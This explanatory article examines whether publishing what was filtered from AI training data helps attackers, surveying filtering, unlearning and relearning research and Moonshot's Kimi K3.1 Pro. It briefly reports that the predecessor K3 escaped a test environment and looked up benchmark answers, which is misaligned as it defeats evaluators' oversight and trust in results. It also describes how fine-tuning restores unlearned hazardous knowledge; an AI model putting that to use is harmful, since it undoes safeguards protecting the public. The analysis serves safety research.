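# Does publicizing what was filtered from AI training data help attackers restore it?

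## What is removed from training data, and what can a developer say about it?

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from the text an AI model will learn from. Developers have ordinary reasons to filter, such as removing duplicates, private data or obscenity. Some now also remove material about weapons or hacking so that the finished model cannot help anyone with either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The company also planned to let anyone download the model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which might restore what the company removed. People disagree about whether a public account of the removed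 material would help someone do this, and the answer depends a good deal on how these models acquire their knowledge.

### How a model learns, and who can change it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters, and they store what the model has learned. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, history, chemistry and much else that the text contains.

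Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pretraining but costs far less. This is a problem for anyone who relies on filtering, because fine-tuning can in principle supply whatever pretraining left out, provided that someone has the right text to train on.

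Who can fine-tune a model depends on how the developer releases it. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's machines. Users reach the model through a website or programming interface, so the company can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's interface. Anyone can download, alter and run the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can take them back after that. Hosting sites can take copies down. Bengio and colleagues note that this deters casual users, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved.

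Most open-weight releases include the weights but not the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore change it however they like, but knows little about what it was trained on or what the developer kept out.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from explaining how to build a weapon. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline such requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge at all. Data filtering keeps text containing that knowledge out of pretraining.

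A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse requests and can also screen questions and answers. If the weights are open, a user can remove the screens and train the refusals out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, illustrates the case for filtering with an example: a would-be bomb-maker gains little from a model that answers every question but has never learned how bombs are made.

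Some researchers also suspect that changes made after pretraining are shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, opens with a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. Unlearning aims to change the model more deeply than refusal training does, and experiments are needed to show how far it succeeds. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) groups the two together as repairs to a finished model and holds that both can be reversed with little computing. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the same work by the AI Security Institute, the British government body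 that took part in it, describes filtering as often needing significantly more computing to undo. This quality is usually called tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a safeguard withstands before the unwanted ability returns.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model picks up from a small share of its documents, but works badly for general dispositions, such as a readiness to be abusive, which need no special knowledge. A filtered model can often still use the missing text if a user supplies it or connects the model to a search tool that finds it (known as retrieval). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer that releases open-weight models, still described reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation as an open research question.

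### How a filter works

A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for any team of people to read. Developers first use software to check every document against a word list, which takes little compute. Documents with at most one listed term go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples, which scores how likely each document is to be of the unwanted kind. Developers leave out documents above a chosen score. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter this way, and the word list alone cleared about nine in ten documents.

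Both stages make mistakes. A keyword list that includes "icing" to catch cake recipes will also catch reports on aircraft wings, which the classifier is meant to let back in. Some recipes will also get through, perhaps because the author used unusual vocabulary or wrote in a language that the classifier handles poorly. A stricter cut-off lets less unwanted text through but removes more harmless text, so setting it always requires a judgment about which error is worse. The unit of removal can also vary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. They found that this reduced the unwanted ability just as much while harming other abilities less.

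Rathi and Radford set out to remove medical knowledge as a proxy, meaning related or less dangerous knowledge that researchers test in place of the hazardous kind. O'Brien and colleagues likewise tested their models on harmless biology questions that specialists had written to be closely related to biological threats. EleutherAI acknowledged that the team could be fairly open about its data and results because the removed knowledge was not unsafe. But much of the public evidence on filtering therefore concerns material that would have done little harm if it had come back, and applying that evidence to truly dangerous material requires an inference. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a dangerous collection would be substantially harder to put together than their proxy was.

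### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a company promises a guild of pastry cooks that its next open-weight model will be unable to explain how to make layer cakes. It filters the recipes out of the pretraining data and then has to decide what to tell the public. It could say any of the following, each more detailed than the last.

1. **That a filter exists.** "We filtered our training data before pretraining."
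2. **Its topics.** "We removed recipes for layer cakes."
3. **Its criteria.** The company states the rule: out goes any text that gives both quantities and baking instructions for a cake of three or more layers. Restaurant reviews, histories of baking and recipes for a plain sponge stay in.
4. **Its tools.** The company publishes the word list, with "ganache" and "crumb coat" on it, together with the trained classifier.
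5. **The removed documents.** The company releases all forty thousand recipes in one file.

Real statements do not always fit one level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filtering of sexual content and personal data from a model's pretraining text, which discloses the topics in very broad terms. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), reporting an experiment at the American developer Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the subject of the removed material and said that a classifier had identified it. Mentioning a classifier reveals much less than publishing one, so this too belongs mainly at the second level. O'Brien and colleagues reached the fourth level by publishing their filter's code, but they withheld the removed documents as a precaution, even though the material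 was only a proxy.

Test results do not belong on this ladder, because they describe the model's performance and contain nothing from which the model could learn. The cake company might report that its model now answers questions about layer cakes no better than a guesser would, and answers questions about bread as well as before. Chen and colleagues reported that their filter cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, measured relative to the score of random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. The name of the test usually reveals the topic, however, and a report that further training easily overcame the filter could encourage someone to try. Still, a developer can publish detailed results while disclosing very little about the filter, or describe the filter at length without showing that it worked.

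### The case for publishing and the case for silence

Those who want more disclosure point out that developers say little about their filtering. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that none of the model providers who reported filtering for safety had described their methods, how much data they removed or how it affected the model. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell a careful filter from a careless one, and other developers cannot learn from either. The complaint has some force because, as the AI Security Institute observes, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights at all. If the public is to accept a release because of the filter, the argument goes, it should be able to examine the filter. Tse and colleagues argue for openness more generally, because it lets outside researchers find faults and compare a developer's claims with a model's behavior. People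 on this side also tend to think that attackers would gain little, since someone looking for dangerous knowledge already knows what they are looking for.

The argument for silence is that filtering details can be an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011 for risks that arise from spreading true information. A good filter records what specialists consider dangerous, so publishing its details would point some readers to subjects they would not have thought of, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Publication, like the release of weights, also cannot be undone, while a company that stays silent can still publish its criteria later. In their work on protein models, Maiwald and colleagues judged that their main finding, that fine-tuning could reverse the filter with modest resources, might itself be an information hazard. They published the finding because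 it showed a need for other safeguards, but withheld the trained models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker here is anyone who wants to restore the removed knowledge in order to misuse it. To restore it by training, an attacker needs to know what the model lacks and which part of that matters. The attacker also needs enough accurate text to teach the missing subject, computing power, and the skill to carry out the training and judge whether it succeeded. An attacker who instead supplies the text by retrieval needs far less computing power and somewhat less skill, but still needs the text.

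O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the hardest of these to obtain, since anyone equipped to fine-tune a model briefly almost certainly has the computing, code and expertise to continue for longer. As evidence, they cite the more than $200,000 it cost to produce the public test questions and document collections from which their own proxy came. That sum covered more than training text, and they infer only that collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting such data relates to its effect on a model.

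The situation is nearly reversed for protein models, where most of the relevant data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding and preparing it out of their estimates, but warned that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. They also note that some actors may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Whether data or skill is scarce therefore varies by field and by attacker.

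Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from least to most capable. Ordinary users don't change a model's weights and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers work with a single machine and public software. Professional teams have more engineering capacity, and the most capable actors have money, data and computing similar to a model developer's. The ranking matters less than the fact that one group can use another's work. If one capable team alters a model and posts the result, ordinary users can download it without having the engineering capacity, money, data or computing themselves.

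The five levels differ in how far they meet these needs. They can give an attacker a target, and those toward the end can also supply data. The later levels also contain specialist judgment that an attacker might lack, but no level supplies computing power or teaches anyone to train a model.

| What the developer discloses | Could it supply a target? | Could it supply suitable data? |
|---|---|---|
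| That a filter exists | Barely: something is missing | No |
| Topics | Yes, in outline | No |
| Criteria | Yes, with its boundaries | No text, only a description of it |
| Tools | Yes, in detail | No text, but a means of sorting it |
| Removed documents | Yes | Yes |

If data is the bottleneck, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, then releasing the filtered documents would help attackers much more than naming the topic. A debate about "disclosure" will be hard to settle unless people specify which level they mean.

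### Marginal help

A disclosure helps an attacker only if it adds to what the attacker already knows or could easily find out. That addition is its marginal help, a concept adapted from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and others, proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, the additional risk to society compared with existing technologies, closed models or another reasonable reference point. The assessment therefore starts with the risks and defenses that would exist without the model. Thinking Machines Lab reasoned this way before releasing its Inkling models, asking whether their weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

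In the cake company example, announcing the filtered topic gives almost no marginal help, because anyone who wanted a layer cake would discover that the model knows nothing about them on asking for a recipe. Publishing the file of forty thousand recipes also gives almost no help if every bookshop sells equally good ones. But the same level of disclosure would help much more if the working recipes had been scattered across obscure websites among many times as many that fail, and the guild's master bakers had spent a year telling them apart. The file would then save a baker that year of expert work, even though every recipe in it was already public.

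An attacker must have everything the attack requires, so a disclosure changes the outcome only for someone who lacks what it reveals and has, or can get, the rest. A list of topics doesn't help a person who can't obtain data, or a laboratory that could have written the list itself. Whether anyone falls between these two cases is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each subject and each level. One such person may be enough, because an altered model spreads easily.

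The measure inherits weaknesses from marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that the effect of a release on later harm is complex to estimate and depends on context, and that increases in risk which look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial total. Disclosures could add up in the same way if several developers each published a detail that seemed harmless alone. The measure also depends heavily on what counts as "easily". Thinking Machines Lab asked whether a model made existing dangerous capabilities meaningfully easier to use, as well as whether it offered new ones. By the same reasoning, a developer gives real help by publishing, in finished form, public information that would take an expert months to assemble.

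## What have developers published about what they removed?

Most developers that filter for safety report it in a sentence or two. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, with a model card, a document describing the models and their tests. The card says that OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. To do this, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, that targeted material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers of the card learn which topics OpenAI filtered, which is the second of the five levels. In the blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues complained about how little companies report and cited this card as an example.

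Google has disclosed less about weapons. Its model card for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models released in March 2025, lists child sexual abuse material and certain personal data among the things Google removed. Beyond that, it mentions only filtering for quality and safety in line with Google's policies. A reader cannot tell whether that filtering covered weapons or hacking, so Google's disclosure on both topics is at the first level.

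Meta gave more detail, but about other material. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes excluding whole websites that Meta's safety standards ranked as harmful, that were known for adult content, or that contained a lot of personal data. A year earlier, Meta had explained that it filtered Llama 2's pretraining data only lightly because it wanted the model to be useful for many tasks, and because a model that has read hateful text may be better at detecting it. Large companies have rarely given a public reason for leaving unpleasant material in.

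Anthropic's August 2025 post on pretraining filtering gave more detail than any of these. Anthropic's researchers named weapons as the topic, reported the drop in harmful capability, and compared several types of classifier, but they were describing models they had trained for an experiment. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a product released the following month, the company wrote only that its data cleaning included deduplication and classification.

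### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October 2026 announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the fullest recent statement by a company about a downloadable model. Most of it covers test results in coding, finance and 3D design, but in one section Moonshot explained how the model had become good at hacking and what the company had done about that. Maier (2026) drew attention to this section in a newsletter article, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and considered it unusual for a product launch.

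Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 that went through much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. A large part of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot did this across hundreds of subject areas at once. According to Maier, as Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model steadily improved at finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them.

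Moonshot traced the improvement to text about computer security in the general mid-training data and to a number of security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers typically give a model more specialized and higher-quality text. The model's ability to attack computers was an unintended result of broad training in programming.

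The company then removed security-related material from both stages. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, an article on a Russian computer security site, adds that Moonshot kept ordinary exercises in writing and debugging programs. This gives a rough idea of what the company removed and kept, but far too little detail to count as the third level, the criteria. Debugging and hacking both begin with finding a mistake in a program, so the difficult decisions must have concerned material that serves both, and readers cannot tell how Moonshot made them.

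This differs from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where researchers trained models from scratch on filtered text. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which already had some skill at hacking. Removing material from the later stages could limit what the new training added but could not erase what K3 had learned in pretraining, so evidence on how well pretraining filters withstand further training does not directly apply to K3.1 Pro.

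### What the removal achieved

To measure the effect, Moonshot trained two versions of the model the same way, one with the security material and one without. It tested both on an internal set of tasks based on real flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to produce a working attack inside a sealed environment. The version with the material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the version without it, which Moonshot released, succeeded on 81.0 percent. Constantin reports that the predecessor, K3, scored 33.3 percent.

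The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it reversed only a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. Maier called the result more modest than Moonshot's framing suggested, because the released model is still far better at these tasks than K3 was. According to Antipov, Moonshot thinks that general skill in programming, finding errors and carrying out long series of steps makes a model better at hacking even without any training in attacks. If so, filtering out security texts can only partly limit the hacking ability of a model that its developer wants to be an excellent programmer.

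Antipov warns against reading the 81 percent score as an ability to break into eight programs out of ten. The model was told that a flaw existed, was given a hint about it, and had no strict limit on time or on how much text it could write. These conditions were probably the same for both versions, so they matter less for comparing the two than for estimating performance in real attacks.

The topic would not surprise an attacker, since hacking is among the first things a developer would think of removing from a model that writes code. An attacker could learn from the names of the two training stages where Moonshot looked, but the names contain no material to train on. The scores are perhaps the most informative, because they suggest how much the model lost. Further training might still achieve more than 90.5 percent, since an attacker would not be limited to the texts that Moonshot took out.

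### Moonshot's release principle

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne. This rule allows the release of a model with any level of hacking ability, as long as another model is already better. According to Maier, Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months, and argued that such capabilities should spread gradually. The company also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

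Constantin reports that Moonshot gave a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a score of 85.7 percent on the same internal test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by nearly five points, but the released version scored nearly five points below it. Someone who wanted an open model for hacking could therefore use V4.1-Flash, which did better on this test, without restoring what Moonshot had removed. For that reason alone, Moonshot's disclosure seems to give attackers little extra help, although it could help them more if open models with stronger hacking skills became harder to get.

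Under a relative rule, however, each release can look harmless while the general level keeps rising, if every developer stays just behind the best model already available. K3 scored 33.3 percent on the test and its successor scored 81.0 percent, but the successor was still acceptable by Moonshot's standard.

### What Moonshot left out, and who has checked

For its open-weight model, Moonshot published neither the removed material nor a tool for finding it. Maier notes that the announcement contains no information on training data or computing that would let a reader trace the model's general gains to a specific cause. Neither he nor Antipov reports how much security material was removed or how the company recognized it. Antipov adds that Moonshot offered no independent evidence that the removal would last, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost ability.

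Moonshot released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Outsiders have since been able to test the finished model. To check the effect of the removal, they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot trained for comparison but did not release, and Moonshot's internal test or a good substitute.

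In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published an assessment of the predecessor, K3, titled *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot measured a similar 33.3 percent for K3, but on a different test, so the agreement is only weak evidence that Moonshot's test is sound.

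No comparable assessment of K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The research organization FAR.AI tested the new model's refusals and found them easy to get around (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Outsiders don't seem to have tested the data removal itself, which matters more once refusals fail because the model can then use whatever it knows.

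### Does the complaint of 2025 still hold?

O'Brien and colleagues had asked for three things: methods, amounts and a measured effect. Companies have not met these demands equally since.

Moonshot published a measured effect by reporting its scores with and without the material. Maier calls such comparisons rare and suggests that people could ask other developers, open and closed, to report them too. Anthropic had also published a measured effect within weeks of the complaint, though for experimental models. The complaint still largely holds for the methods and amounts behind released models. Moonshot named the stages from which it removed material but apparently didn't say how it removed the material or how much it removed. The Beam report, also from 2026, is similarly broad.

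Companies may find it easier to publish the effect of filtering than the method, because publishing the effect makes them look responsible and reveals little about how they work. A figure such as 81 percent contains no method for a competitor to copy and no data for an attacker to train on, so companies have both commercial and safety reasons to publish results before methods.

### What the Deep Ignorance team released

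In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues published all three things for their own filters. They trained several models of the same size and design, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered with differing strictness, and compared the scores. The stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter second stage, which used more specialized text. A milder version, which used a classifier to spare harmless documents in the second stage, removed 4.96 percent there. The team deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They estimated that running the classifier added less than one percent to the computing needed for training.

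Publishing the share of data removed helps other developers judge how much a filter harms a model's general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they had expected such a large cut to do more damage. Because the model kept most of its general abilities, they came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. Competitors could not have learned this from a company that published only "we filtered for biology."

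O'Brien and colleagues released their models, the filter's code, and the code for testing the models. They withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution."

Apart from the harmlessness of the proxy, the team gave several reasons for thinking that the rest was safe to publish. Their data came from existing collections, they had introduced no new attack methods, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. They also expected openness to help other researchers, who could compare the filtered models with the unfiltered one to learn what missing data does to a neural network, and they invited people to look for situations in which filtering fails.

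O'Brien and colleagues also risked less by publishing their filter because they used an existing public test as their target, a choice they discuss as a limitation. Their criteria therefore contained little expert judgment about danger that other people had not already published. A developer filtering out truly dangerous knowledge would have to decide exactly where acceptable knowledge ends, and if it paid specialists to draw that boundary, publishing the result would reveal much more. The case shows that a team can responsibly publish a filter for proxy knowledge, but it offers limited guidance on what a company should do with a filter for truly dangerous knowledge.

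### How the makers of WMDP handled release

The public test was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks, and to practice removing such knowledge. They faced the same problem as a developer with a filter. A good test of dangerous knowledge has to specify what that knowledge is, so publishing the test reveals this to everyone.

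They dealt with this partly by asking only about proxy knowledge, and they removed sensitive items before publication. Anyone can read the remaining questions. On the five levels, this counts as disclosing topics along with worked examples of what they cover. There are more than a thousand biology questions alone, so they reveal much more than a one-line statement such as OpenAI's.

The makers also assembled 24,453 documents on the biology topics, for researchers who want to make a model forget the subject or test whether it has. Unlike with the questions, people have to apply for access to this collection, as O'Brien and colleagues note. The documents are scientific papers, so the makers mainly restricted access to the selection. That makes sense if suitable data is an attacker's main bottleneck.

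Research continued under this arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues used the collection to build their filter and then to attack their own models, and many other teams have used the questions to test safeguards. An application process depends on who reviews the applications and whether approved readers keep the files private. But it is a working alternative to either publishing a collection or hiding it, and none of the companies above has offered one for its own filter.

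### Which levels are common

The table shows the highest level each case reached for material that could help someone do serious harm. Meta's account hardly covers weapons, so the table shows its level for the material it did describe.

| Case | Highest level reached | What else the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Topics | That it reused filters from an earlier model |
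| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | That a filter exists | Other topics, such as personal data |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Topics | That it excluded whole websites |
| Anthropic's experiment (2025) | Topics | Types of classifier, measured effect |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Topics | Training stages, measured effect |
| O'Brien and colleagues (2025) | Tools, for proxy knowledge | Amount removed, measured effect |
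| WMDP (2024) | Topics with examples; documents on application | Not a filter, but a test and related reading |

The companies have all published only at the first or second level. None has published its exact rule for separating dangerous text from harmless text, let alone a word list or a trained classifier. Only researchers working with proxy knowledge have published at the fourth level, and nobody in the table has released a collection of removed documents to the general public.

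Developers' stated reasons do not explain this pattern very well. Companies rarely say why they disclose no more than they do. O'Brien and colleagues withheld documents out of caution, and the team behind the 2026 protein models did so because of information hazards, but both were researchers explaining an exception to a general policy of openness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies have two other motives, since details of pretraining are valuable to competitors and can expose a company to copyright lawsuits. Either motive would keep a company quiet about its filter even if publication carried no risk of misuse.

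Outside pressure may also push companies to make these announcements. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot made its announcement about a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking. Constantin notes that K3 had also attracted scrutiny in August, after it escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers to a benchmark online. Such a company has good reason to show that it takes hacking seriously, and it can do so by publishing only a topic and a score.

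Companies may stay silent for commercial or safety reasons, so a company's silence is poor evidence that it considers disclosure dangerous. No company in the table has published detailed criteria for truly dangerous material, so there is no record of what happens when one does. Estimates of how much such criteria would help an attacker have to come from experiments on models and from other fields where people have published lists of dangerous things.

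## If a model was made to forget after training, does an attacker need to know what was removed?

An attacker usually doesn't need to know what was removed. Most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the model's weights, and further training can bring it back. In many experiments the training text didn't contain the forgotten material, and in some it wasn't even on the same subject. With these models, an attacker gains almost nothing from the developer's account of what it removed. However, some newer methods withstand training on unrelated text much better than training on text about the removed subject, so knowing what was removed can help an attacker there.

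### Hiding and erasing

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. Nobody has a full list of a large language model's abilities, so they used small models whose abilities they had built in or taught through artificial tasks. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on examples in which the two counts always differed by the same number. A model can learn this task by keeping its old counter and adding a constant. The added constant is a simple wrapper. The old ability returned after the researchers disabled a few weights or briefly trained the model on its earlier task.

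This evidence comes from toy models, plus a check on small models trained on simple stories. It concerns fine-tuning in general, but it bears on unlearning because most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. One common approach runs training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it. Another, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's internal response to the unwanted subject.

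Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, suggest that the first approach might hide knowledge without erasing it because it makes each word of a text less likely but leaves the associations between the words in place. To illustrate this, they taught a model lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", made it forget the pair, and then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After enough of this training, the model supplied "Mark" every time if the original lists had repeated the pair often, but never if the pair had appeared only once. Strongly linked knowledge may therefore be the hardest to remove, because any surviving part can lead the model to the rest.

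*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines erasing strictly. If a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, unlearning has erased that fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero. A model that meets this standard can still guess, but its weights no longer favor the right answer.

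Deeb and Roger estimated how far real unlearning methods fall short. They made models forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The facts gave no clues about one another, so any that the models recovered in testing must already have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. In a harder test, a model had learned to withhold some invented people's birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays rose from 35 to 83 percent.

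The result was weaker for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. The recovery rate for these facts stayed below 35 percent with two of the three unlearning methods. Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that a model first has to learn by fine-tuning, so methods may look more thorough in those studies than they would on knowledge from pretraining.

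### Does the training text have to be on the subject?

Deeb and Roger assumed an attacker who held some of the forgotten facts, which an outsider often would not. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew less. They made models forget hazardous material from the WMDP collection, then trained them on general public text about related subjects, after checking that the text answered none of the test questions. A second language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. For one unlearning method, the average score rose from 1.27 to 6.2, about what it was before unlearning. This attacker needed to know the topic, the second of the five levels of disclosure, but did not need the removed documents.

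An attacker may not even need to know what topic was removed. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that a very small amount of text containing none of the tested knowledge could restore most of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

"Unrelated" can mean different things in these studies. If the cake company had made its model forget layer cakes, someone could retrain it on layer cake recipes (the target), on bread recipes that the company wanted the model to keep (retained text), or on tax law. Łucki and colleagues' finding concerns retained text, which can come from the same broad field as the target. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds on one model, which had been made to forget a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. Unlearning reduced its accuracy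 on that collection from 78.9 percent to zero. The table shows its accuracy after further training, with the amount of text given relative to the size of the forgotten collection.

| Text used for further training | A tenth as much text | 60 percent as much | An equal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten text itself | 67.3% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retained text from the same field | 0.05% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
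| Unrelated text | 0.02% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

An attacker who has the forgotten text needs much less of it than of unrelated text. But unrelated text is free and plentiful, and in the last column it restores more than four fifths of the original accuracy. Training on less text also saves computing, but that saving is unlikely to decide whether an attack happens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even against a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

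The experiment may exaggerate what unrelated text can do, because Xu and colleagues had put the model through a hundred removal requests in a row, which badly damaged its other abilities as well. Part of what the unrelated text restored may have been the model's general ability to produce sensible text.

Researchers also disagree about how much the topic matters. In experiments with the BLUR benchmark, models recovered more forgotten material when the training text was closer to the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated the experiments and noticed that some models had received more training than others because the sets of text differed in size. When they gave every model the same amount of training and recorded its best result at any point, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless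 filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

Yoon and colleagues think the form of the sentences used in further training matters more than their subject. They made models forget the full names of invented authors, then trained them further either on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions that, like the test, asked for full names, but of different authors. Training on the full-name questions restored more of the forgotten names with every unlearning method they tried, and in one comparison training on the other facts restored none.

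Hu and colleagues had concluded from a second experiment, which used lists of names, that related text works better. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the forgotten pair every time, compared with 20 percent of the time for other English names and 9 percent for gibberish. But the most successful text resembled the forgotten lists in form as well as content. Japanese text ending in the same name did no better than gibberish, which is easier to explain if form matters. If Yoon and colleagues are right, a developer's list of removed topics leaves out much of what makes relearning work.

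### How well the best methods hold up

Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes of unlearning by whether the knowledge can be restored and whether the model keeps its other abilities. Developers want the target knowledge permanently removed and everything else intact, but the main experiments never achieved this. Retraining on even a tenth of the forgotten text restored performance. The method that came closest changes only the most influential weights. In one run, it cut accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and retraining on text the model was meant to retain raised it only to 46.9 percent. In another run, retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy from 27.8 to 31.5 percent.

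They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible," and the qualifier is justified because they tried to reverse it only with retained or unrelated text, never with the forgotten text. The unlearning also lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 to 14 points on material it was supposed to keep. The result suggests that careful unlearning can defeat an attacker who doesn't know what was removed, but it doesn't show how the same model would fare against one who does.

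Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested further training on retained text, on the forgotten text, and on both together. They used material about invented authors and scored how much of the forgotten material a model gave back, from 0 to 1. A model of three billion parameters scored 0.054 after unlearning with RMU and 0.123 after further training on retained text, so it looked fairly robust. Training on both kinds of text raised the score to 0.755. The forgotten text alone raised it only to 0.139, so training on forgotten text doesn't always restore much more than training on retained text. But anyone who had tested the model with retained text alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

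The researchers' partial explanation is that training changes a weight only if the training text activates the part of the network that the weight serves. If unlearning alters weights that respond mainly to the forgotten subject, training on retained text will hardly change them, so the unlearning will last. Text on the forgotten subject activates those weights again, so training on it can undo the unlearning. A method that changes only those weights can therefore resist an uninformed attacker better than an informed one.

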